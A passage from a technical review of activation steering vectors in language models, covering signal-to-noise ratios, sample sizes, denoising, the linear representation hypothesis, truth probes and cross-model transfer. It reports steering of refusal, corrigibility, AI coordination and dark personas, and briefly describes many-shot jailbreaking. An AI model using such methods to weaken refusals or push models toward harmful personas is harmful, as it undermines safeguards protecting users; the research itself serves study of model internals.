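where v is the steering vector, and tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour, summed over all entries. Unlike d′, it counts scatter in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the vector. Suppose an activation has 4,000 entries, each with a variance of 0.01 in both groups, and the vector has length 2. The ratio is 4 / (40 + 40) = 0.05, which looks hopeless. But if the scatter is the same in all directions, the standard deviation along the vector is only 0.1, and the two groups lie 20 standard deviations apart. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking datasets and layers, while its absolute size is hard to interpret.

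The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also determines how much random error remains in the average. If the two groups vary independently, a vector made from n pairs has a cosine similarity of about 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR)) with the vector that unlimited data would give. With 400 pairs, the similarity is about 0.98 at an SNR of 0.05 and 0.82 at an SNR of 0.005.

The 38 datasets covered personas (26), truthfulness (5) and safety (7). Bhattarai and Alhanai made vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, treating each dataset at each layer as one observation. Across all six models, the correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.76, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. Removing either the average differences between layers or those between datasets lowered the correlation only to 0.74. The rank correlation was 0.72 with layer differences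 removed but 0.56 with dataset differences removed, so SNR is better for ranking datasets than for ranking the layers of a single dataset.

Directional agreement predicted steerability about as well as SNR did. SNR had the higher ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. A measure of how many dimensions the differences occupy was a poor predictor, and its correlation with steerability was negative for personas but positive for safety and truthfulness. A longer vector raises SNR and also gives a bigger push, so Bhattarai and Alhanai tested SNR's numerator and denominator separately on the persona data. SNR predicted steerability better than either part in all but one model, so vector length probably doesn't fully explain why SNR predicts steerability.

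To find out what SNR detects, they ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction of the concept. They built artificial activations by adding up many features, each with its own direction:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the true direction of the target concept. The other v's are distractors, and only 20 to 120 of them are active in any one activation. The coefficient α was slightly higher on average in the positive examples than in the negative ones, while the distractors had the same distribution in both groups. Bhattarai and Alhanai made a vector from 400 pairs in the usual way and compared it with v₀. Over 6,000 runs, the cosine similarity between the vector and v₀ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with SNR and −0.33 with the number of active distractors. It had almost no correlation with how much the feature directions overlapped.

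They conclude that SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how well the average recovers the concept's true direction. The simulation nearly guarantees this result, because its two groups differ on average only in the target concept. Only random error can then move the vector away from the true direction, and SNR measures random error. If the positive examples had also been consistently longer, SNR would have gone up while the vector moved away from v₀. In real data, a high SNR shows that the two groups differ consistently, but the difference may not be the intended concept.

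Bhattarai and Alhanai list similar limits. Their results are correlations, so an unknown third factor could produce both good separation and good steering. They tested only CAA and only multiple-choice questions, and didn't check whether well-separated vectors make free text less fluent.

### Whether more data gives the same vector

A steering vector isn't a reliable estimate if it changes with each new sample of prompts. Braun's thesis compared vectors made from small samples with one made from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer pairs to reach these levels. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the similarity somewhat.

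Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran a cleaner test with separate samples. They had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honest work towards a goal and exploiting the reward system for credit. Each side of a pair had 1,000 stories across five languages and ten genres. The generator wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, so that the two sides would differ only in the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and took the difference between the two sides' means.

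When they split the stories into two halves with no story in common, the two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995. Small samples did far worse:

| Stories on each side | Similarity of two independent vectors | Score for classifying new stories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |

The ranges cover three models. The classification score is the probability that a random story with the concept lies further along the vector than a random story with its opposite, so guessing would give 0.5.

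Random error alone explains most of this pattern. Two vectors with the same true mean and independent errors should have a similarity of 1 / (1 + k/n), where n is the number of stories and k depends on the scatter. A similarity of 0.43 at 8 stories gives a k of about 10.6. With that value, the formula predicts 0.92 at 128 stories, which is in the middle of the observed range, and 0.98 for halves of 500 stories, which is slightly below what Scherbakov and colleagues found.

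The table also shows why a vector can classify well but steer poorly. If two eight-story vectors have a similarity of 0.43, each has a similarity of about 0.66 with the vector that unlimited data would give. The useful part of each vector is therefore 0.66 of its length, and the error, at right angles to the useful part, is 0.75. The error matters little in classification as long as the stories don't vary much along it, but steering adds it to the model's activations at every step, along with the useful part.

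Scherbakov and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the prompt format than Braun's group did. They presented the stories in five ways, from bare text to a reply in a chat, and the vectors from Qwen3-8B had average similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. The results probably differ because Scherbakov's group always took activations from the same hundreds of story tokens, whereas Braun's group used one token whose role changed with the format.

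Agreement between vectors from two halves of the stories shows that the result is reproducible, but both vectors can contain the same artefacts. For example, if the language models write every story about deception in a darker tone, both halves contain that tone. A better check is to make the vector from one generator's stories and test it on the other's, because the hold-out generator's habits can't affect the vector. Vectors tested this way scored 0.993 to 0.998 at classifying the other generator's stories, though the two models may share many habits.

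The vectors also changed what the models wrote. Scherbakov and colleagues added them while the models answered neutral prompts, and had another model rate the answers for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength, the combined scores averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. Some replies could still have moved away from the concept, because an average doesn't show individual results.

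### Attempts to clean the average

An early method dealt with a feature that all activations share. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to make vectors from a single set of texts, such as fantasy stories, for which there is no obvious opposite. They describe an activation as

x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

where f is the wanted feature, b is an offset present in all of the model's activations and v_i is specific to the text. Averaging removes the v_i but leaves αf + b, and b can be large. Mean-centring estimates b by averaging activations over a sample of general text, then subtracts it.

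Jorgensen and colleagues ranked GPT-2-XL's vocabulary by how well each token matched each vector. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same top five tokens, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the top tokens were words like "enchanted", "interstellar" and "victorious". Centring also improved simple function vectors. At layer 15 of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mainly because of large gains on capital cities and English–French translation. It didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help.

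CAA and ActAdd already remove b by subtracting one set of activations from another, so centring can't fix their remaining problems. Centring also leaves in any other feature specific to the chosen texts. One of Jorgensen and colleagues' datasets is "loving" text written by GPT-3.5, and a vector made from it may contain some of GPT-3.5's style as well as affection.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to remove the noise from each activation before averaging. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 131,072 parts, kept the parts whose average activity differed most between the two sides, and rebuilt the activations from those. They measured the success rate in Llama-3.1-8B as the share of 50 prompts per concept that gave the wanted output with steering, minus the share that did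 so without it. For difference-in-means vectors, the success rate rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy at the best setting and from 38% to 46% for AI coordination, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal.

Those figures use the best of four settings for each concept. When all six concepts shared one setting, the average success rate was between 19.0% and 23.3%, depending on the setting, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary vectors. On 50 prompts, a single prompt changes the success rate by 2 percentage points, so these gains are within the range of chance. For vectors from a linear classifier, all four settings lowered the average. Zhao and colleagues did find that success generally fell as they put more of the discarded parts back, which supports the idea that noise does harm. But their filter selects for differences between the two sides, so it would not remove a consistent artefact such as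 answer length.

Consistent artefacts have to be removed from the prompts themselves, which AutoLexSteer aims to do. To make a vector that moves a model from "treasury" to "bank", Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o write two lists of clues for a guessing game. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". One list adds clues for a bank, such as "teller", and the other adds clues for a treasury, such as "bonds". The shared clues keep the topic constant, so the difference between the lists should mostly reflect what distinguishes the two words.

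Four filters then remove bad pairs:

1. A rule-based check rejects lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or an empty word like "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks that the clues fit and that the lists are balanced.
3. A classifier tests whether the model's own activations distinguish the two lists.
4. A last step removes near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain. GPT-4o rated Llama-3.1-8B's steered sentences from 0 to 2 for how clearly they moved to the target word. The average rating over 15 target words was 0.66 on sentences that would naturally have ended in the source word, and 0.18 on unrelated sentences.

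Wang and colleagues also applied the method to two behaviours and compared it with CAA using the same scale. The target behaviour was appropriate for the relevant prompts but not for the unrelated ones.

| | Refusal, relevant prompts | Refusal, unrelated prompts | Honesty, relevant prompts | Honesty, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
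| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue-list vectors had a stronger effect than the CAA vectors where the effect was wanted, and scored about half as high where it wasn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast quality, because each clue-list vector averages three vectors with different source words, and the CAA vectors came from multiple-choice questions while the test used free text. Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary because they chose the source words by hand.

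A vector built from a tightly matched contrast can also fail on other source words. The treasury vector reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but when the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch", steering produced some related word other than "bank". Vectors that turned different source words into the same target had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

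## Whether a concept has the same direction in every context

Wang and colleagues' vectors towards "bank" pointed in quite different directions depending on the word they started from. Part of this is ordinary geometry, because the direction to a fixed point depends on the starting point. If three words are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the step from the first to the third is (−1, 0, 1), the step from the second to the third is (0, −1, 1), and the cosine similarity of the two steps is only 0.5. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, found that in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the direction from 7 to 0 resembled the direction from 9 to 0, but not the one from 6 to 0.

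A behaviour with a clear opposite avoids this problem, because every pair of examples contrasts the behaviour with the same opposite. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that a behaviour like this has the same direction in every context. But even if this prediction is false, a vector can work well on prompts similar to the ones used to make it.

### Local and global linearity

Let f(h) be the model's score for a behaviour when its activation is h. For a small change δ,

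f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + g(h) · δ

where g(h) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f at h. Local linearity means that this approximation holds near one activation. Global linearity also requires g to be the same at every activation. If a vector raises the score on prompts near the extraction data, it has a positive product with g there, which leaves open what g is elsewhere.

Suppose the activations for a concept lie on a circle, at (cos θ, sin θ), and moving anticlockwise means having more of the concept. The concept's direction is then (−sin θ, cos θ), which changes with θ. A researcher who makes a steering vector at θ = 0 gets (0, 1).

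| Position of the prompt | Direction of the concept there | Cosine similarity with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 20° | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.94 |
| 90° | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 180° | (0, −1) | −1 |

The vector works at 0° and 20°, initially has no effect at 90°, and has the opposite effect at 180°. If all the test prompts lie within 20° of the starting point, the vector works on all of them, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the concept has the same direction in every context.

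### The argument for a shared direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that people use "linear" in three senses. The word can mean that all steps from one value of a concept to the other are parallel, that a linear classifier can read the concept from the activation, or that adding a vector changes this concept and no other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that papers also cite the hypothesis simply to justify linear methods such as steering vectors.

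Park and colleagues prove that the three senses fit together at the model's last step. Let h be the final activation and u(y) the unembedding vector of token y, meaning the numbers by which the model multiplies h to get that token's logit. The preference for "queen" over "king" is then

m = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

Suppose that queen − king, woman − man and all similar differences are parallel to one direction g. Then m = α(h · g), where α is a positive number that depends on the word pair, so a classifier with weights g can detect the concept. Adding λv to h changes m by λα(v · g). This change doesn't depend on h, so for a given word pair the vector has the same effect in every context. It also doesn't change other concepts if v is at right angles to their directions. Park and colleagues require these right angles only for concepts that can vary independently of the first, as language and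 gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

They tested the assumption of parallel differences on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb tenses, plurals, male and female words, and pairs of languages. For each word pair, they measured how far its difference pointed along the average difference of the other pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the real pairs agreed with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. They also steered the model on the prompt "Long live the", where the most likely next word was originally "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king".

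Agreeing better than random pairs is a weak test, because differences that share only a modest component would also pass. The proof covers only the final activation. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, where researchers usually add steering vectors. Any vector added there passes through non-linear layers before it reaches the step the proof describes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept, and no such pairs exist for truthfulness. One pair can also differ in several concepts.

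Park and colleagues' mathematics also shows a weakness of cosine similarity. If one multiplies all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all final activations by the inverse of A's transpose, every logit stays the same but the angles change. For example, a matrix that keeps (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a similarity of 0 into 0.71. Training depends on the representations only through the probabilities, so it doesn't single out one set of angles. Park and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, which corrects for how the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary vary:

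⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

Under this measure, most of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, as they should be if they can vary independently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore weaker evidence against a shared direction than a test showing that one vector doesn't have the other's effect.

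The right angles are in dispute. A follow-up, Park et al.'s *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, represents categories as polytopes (polygons in many dimensions), and tests this on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes in both papers appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. This objection concerns the angles between concepts. It is weaker against the finding that word pairs for one concept point the same way, because that finding is based on a comparison with random pairs.

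### Vectors moved into another model

If a steering vector captured an accident of one model, it should not work in another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, ran the same texts through two models and found the matrix that best turned one model's activations into the other's. They then multiplied a steering vector from the first model by this matrix and added the result to the second. They did this for 11 concepts in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the behaviours from the CAA paper, they measured the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour:

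| Behaviour and steered model | No steering | Model's own vector | Vectors from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, Llama 2 | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Coordination with other AIs, Llama 2 | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1%, 75.0% |
| Coordination with other AIs, Qwen2 | 9.4% | 11.4% | 11.3%, 11.3% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7%, 33.0% |

Vectors taken from other models worked about as well as the model's own, and they failed where its own vector failed. Qwen2's vector for coordination barely changed the probability in Qwen2 but raised it by 43 percentage points in Llama 2.

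These results are less impressive than they look, because Huang and colleagues fitted the matrix on the same contrasting texts that define the vector. A matrix between spaces with thousands of dimensions can match a few hundred texts exactly. The mapped vector is then identical to the target model's own vector, regardless of what the two models have in common. A matrix fitted on one concept's texts also worked for the vectors of other concepts, which is more informative.

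Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, avoided this problem by fitting their matrix on the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens, without any steering data. They mapped steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter model, where they mostly had effects similar to those of the model's own vectors. The method also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 models. Their explanation is that part of a vector added to the residual stream at an early layer remains at the final layer, where it raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way. The models in each test came from one family and shared a vocabulary, so the result may not hold for unrelated models.

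Transfer between models is good evidence that a vector captures something both models learned from similar text. It is weaker evidence that the direction stays the same across contexts. A matrix that turns a circle into an ellipse also turns the tangent at each point on the circle into the tangent at the matching point on the ellipse. Two models could therefore share a curved representation, and a vector transferred from one to the other would work and fail on the same kinds of prompts in both.

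### Circles, layers and clouds

Some concepts lie on a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that days of the week and months of the year form circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months, for example to find the day two days after Saturday.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from each day to the next points 51 degrees away from the step before it. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, −0.22 with the one after that and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps lead back to the start, so their average is zero. A researcher who used the CAA recipe to find a vector for "the next day" would get a zero vector, even though the model represents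 the days in an orderly way. A rotation would move every day to the next, which adding a constant vector cannot do.

Days and months are cyclical, so it's unsurprising that a model arranges them in a circle. These examples show that a concept's direction can turn and that the model uses such a concept, but they don't show that the model represents honesty or refusal along a curve.

Networks can also encode concepts by magnitude rather than by a single direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a single running state, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in that state, stored the token at each position at a different scale, like the layers of an onion. Any direction cuts through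 several layers, so no direction isolates one position. Networks with 128 or more numbers learned separate linear subspaces for the positions instead. Transformers have far more numbers in each activation, and because they rescale their activations, they would lose any information held only in an activation's overall length. The result shows that networks don't always use directions, but these differences make it weak evidence about steering.

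In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the single direction with a region of directions. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" or "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. They drew 1,000 random samples of texts from each set of 10,000, trained a linear classifier on the activations for each sample, and kept its weights as a vector. They then computed the mean and variance of each entry across a concept's 1,000 vectors, and drew new vectors from within one standard deviation of the mean. When they steered models to write more joyful film reviews, these vectors gave a better balance of joy and fluency than a difference in means or a single classifier.

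Zhao and colleagues take the spread as a sign that a concept may occupy several dimensions, but a concept with one direction would also produce a spread, since each classifier sees a different random sample and makes a different error. The vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from small samples of stories scattered in the same way and converged as the samples grew. Showing that the direction itself varies requires comparing vectors from contexts that differ in a known way and checking that the vectors still differ with more data.

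### Truth across subjects and sentence forms

Truth suits this comparison because statements about both geography and arithmetic can be true or false. Researchers train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations, on one kind of text and test it on another. The probe's weights give a truth direction. Researchers usually score the probe by AUROC, which Scherbakov and colleagues also used for classifying stories. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones but labels them the wrong way round.

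Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had three models answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes transferred among three datasets of factual recall but mostly failed on biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5, while the pair for two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity also transferred better (correlation 0.59). For each dataset, the best combination of the other six directions did worse than the dataset's own probe, so at least part of each direction was missing from all the others.

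A similarity of 0.4 is far above what random directions would give, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. Probe weights also depend on the scatter of the data, because a classifier gives less weight to noisy entries. Suppose the step from wrong to right is (1, 1) in two tasks, but the two entries have variances of 1 and 9 in one task and 9 and 1 in the other. A difference in means would give the same steering vector for both tasks, but the best classifiers would have weights proportional to (1, 0.11) and (0.11, 1), with a similarity of only 0.22.

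A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate probes, and so did the plain sum of the separate probes. Both results are possible without a shared direction. The sum of seven vectors of equal length at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.38 with each of them, which can be enough to read a property if the other six vectors add little noise. But if someone steered with that sum on one task, six of its seven parts would be unrelated to the task.

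*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets and between 0.18 and 0.47, which is below chance, on a fourth, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99 there, so the activations did contain the information, but its direction had a similarity of only 0.08 to the TruthfulQA one. Training one probe on several datasets raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, depending on the model and the dataset, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models. So some models have a direction that works for several datasets, but training on a single dataset doesn't find it.

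In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give the clearest explanation for a reversal. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score on the negated statements was close to 0 because the probe classified true statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of statements.

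They traced this to two directions, using a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues. One is a general direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a "not". The other, which they call polarity-dependent, is a direction along which true and false statements swap sides when they contain a "not". At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

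Invented numbers show how this would affect a steering vector. Let the general direction be the first axis and the polarity-dependent one the second:

| Stage | Step from false to true, plain statements | Step from false to true, negated statements | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 |
| Transition | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Later | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |

A vector made from plain statements would push negated ones towards falsehood at the early stage, have no effect on their truth in the transition, and push them towards truth later. As with randomised answer letters, the second entry cancels in an average over equal numbers of plain and negated statements. The direction differs between contexts here because it is the sum of a fixed direction and a part that depends on whether the sentence is negated, which a researcher can balance in the extraction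 data.

Other differences between contexts were harder to explain. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, probes from these prompts were almost at right angles to probes from bare statements, while different wordings of the question gave similar probes. Yet on the plain and negated facts, the probes from bare statements failed sharply only at certain layers. This again shows that cosine similarity can understate how well a direction transfers.

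Harder tasks caused more lasting failures. One task asked whether exactly two of the cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums like 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on the factual statements. So truth can share a direction across arithmetic and geography even though it does not share one across two counting tasks about cities.

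Longer statements were also more difficult, so length may explain some of the decline. Poulis and colleagues did not examine what the models wrote, and probes are indirect evidence about steering. Even in Park and colleagues' framework, the direction used to read a concept differs from the vector used to change it unless one applies their correction.

### The same relation in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, compared what stays the same across contexts with what changes the output in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each prompt gave five solved examples of a relation, such as words and their antonyms. Each relation came in three forms: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice in English. An ideal representation f of the relation would satisfy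 f(t(x)) = f(x) for every prompt x and every change t that affects only the prompt's form.

They built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For function vectors, they chose the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, 20 in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. For what they call concept vectors, they chose the three heads whose outputs were most alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the form of the prompt.

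Function vectors for open questions grouped by relation, even across languages, but those for multiple-choice questions grouped together regardless of relation. The vector for a multiple-choice antonym question was therefore more similar to the vector for a multiple-choice category question than to the one for an open antonym question. Choosing the attention heads by their effect on all three forms of the antonym task didn't help, because 89% of the selected heads stayed the same. Concept vectors were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to answer format in their steering vectors.

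To test the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations, so that either relation could apply to the last word. They then added an antonym vector.

- Function vectors worked better when they came from English open questions, the same form as the test.
- Concept vectors worked better when they came from French antonyms.
- Neither did much when it came from multiple-choice questions.

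A concept vector kept its effect at a similarity of 0.8 but not at 0.7. These two values don't establish a general threshold, because the 0.7 also reflects a change from writing a word to choosing a letter.

With no examples in the prompt, function vectors did far better, at 50% against 14% in the smaller model and 58% against 2% in the larger. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors also carry details of the task, such as the kind of answer required, and that the model can't produce the right output without these details. Neither kind of vector is therefore universal, because the details that make a function vector effective on a prompt without examples also tie it to one format, while the more stable concept vector needs a prompt that already supplies them.

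For "previous" and "next", they found no stable direction. The best head scored 0.16 on their measure of agreement with the concept, compared with 0.75 for relations like antonyms. The larger model still answered 98% of questions about the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as weekdays and the alphabet. On letter puzzles that need the same idea, its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and zero when ten or more letters were shuffled. They suggest that the model relies on memorised lists instead of a general notion of "next", but acknowledge that it may represent the notion non-linearly, which their method would have missed. The circle of weekdays is an example, because moving to the next day is always the same rotation but the direction of the step changes from day to day.

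## Why the same added vector moves one prompt and not another

Suppose a concept has the same direction in every context and a researcher has found it. Adding the vector then puts the same amount of the concept into every activation. The answer may still change on one prompt and not another, because the later layers use the concept differently depending on the prompt, and because some prompts start much closer to the point where the answer flips.

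### The first-order effect

Let h(x) be the activation of prompt x at the steering layer, and let F stand for everything the model computes after that layer. The score is m = F(h(x)) without steering and F(h(x) + λv) with it. If the addition is small enough for local linearity to hold,

Δm ≈ λ g(x) · v

Here Δm is the change in the score and g(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of m at h(x). λ and v are the same for every prompt, so any difference between prompts in the first-order effect comes from g(x).

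The product g(x) · v equals the length of the gradient times the length of the vector times the cosine similarity between them. With a gradient of length 0.5, a vector of length 4 and a similarity of 0.3, each unit of strength adds 0.6 to the score. On a prompt with the same gradient length but a similarity of −0.1, each unit subtracts 0.2, so the prompt is anti-steerable. A prompt can also fail to respond because its gradient is very short, even if the similarity is high.

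The gradient changes with the prompt partly because the feed-forward layers aren't linear. In many recent models they multiply pairs of numbers computed from the activation. Take an activation with two entries, where the first holds the concept, and suppose that m is simply the product of the two. Adding the vector (1, 0) then does this:

| Activation | m before | m after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
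| (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The vector adds one unit of the concept to each prompt, but whether the score rises, stays the same or falls depends on the second entry, which the vector doesn't change.

Attention also makes g depend on the prompt. F also takes the activations at other tokens as input, so a vector added at the last token can change how much that token attends to an earlier instruction. The information it gets from the instruction depends on what the instruction says.

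The first-order formula is accurate only while g stays roughly constant between h(x) and h(x) + λv. The next term accounts for changes in g along the way:

Δm ≈ λ g(x) · v + ½ λ² vᵀH(x)v

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of F. Suppose that vᵀHv is −0.2 on two prompts, while g · v is 0.5 on one and 0.05 on the other. At a strength of 1, the first prompt's score rises by 0.4, but the second's falls by 0.05 even though its gradient favours the vector. The first prompt's score peaks at a strength of 2.5 and is back where it started at 5. So the second-order term matters at high strengths, and at ordinary strengths it matters on prompts with a weak first-order effect.

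The slope that Tan's group used to measure steerability does not capture this effect. They used strengths symmetric around zero, so a λ² term shifts the scores at both ends equally and leaves the slope unchanged. The second prompt would have a slope of +0.05 and count as steerable, even though adding the vector at a strength of 1 lowers its score.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which the relevant activations lie along a curve. The model predicts numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and the steering vector is a difference in means meant to raise the predicted average. Adding the vector moved that average from 300 to 500 but also made the predictions far more spread out. Moving the activation along the curve raised the average while keeping the predictions close to the shape of a normal distribution.

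### From a change in score to a change of answer

Even a vector with the same g · v on every prompt would look unreliable to someone who reads only the answers. With two possible answers, m is the log-odds of the target answer, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the other answer's probability. Suppose a vector adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of three prompts:

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
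|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 99% |

If the software always picks the more likely answer, the vector changes the answer only on the second prompt. Probability changes fastest at a log-odds of 0 and about 14 times more slowly at −4. If the effect stayed linear, doubling the strength would bring the first prompt to 50% and the second to 95%. More strength would not help on an anti-steerable prompt.

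### Adding steering to examples in the prompt

A prompt's starting log-odds depend on what it contains, including any examples of the behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one formula for both influences. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" after up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a persona. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In the notation used so far, their formula is

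m = b + aλ + γN^(1−α)

where m is the log-odds of the persona's answer, b is its value with no steering and no examples, a is the effect of one unit of strength, and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and α set how quickly the examples add up. With α between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula follows Bayes' rule, where the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its prior log-odds plus the evidence for it. Bigelow and colleagues treat the persona as the hypothesis, the examples as evidence, and steering as a change to the prior.

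With the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes m = −4 + 2λ + √N. Without examples, m is −4 before steering, and adding the vector at strength λ = 1 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 2% to 12%. With nine examples, m is −1 before steering, and adding the same vector at the same strength raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

Setting m to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

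N* = [−(aλ + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the same invented values, this number is 36 at a strength of −1, 16 without steering, 4 at a strength of 1 and zero at a strength of 2. A few more examples or a slightly higher strength can switch the answer near the crossover, but the same change has hardly any visible effect far from it. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies them.

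To test the formula, the researchers combined 29 strengths between −3 and 3 with 25 different numbers of examples, giving 725 values for each persona. They fitted the four constants to the results at most of the strengths and predicted the results at the rest. Predicted and actual values had an average correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities and a correlation of 0.97 for the crossover points. Three other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 for the probabilities. The fit was somewhat worse, at 0.87, for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science.

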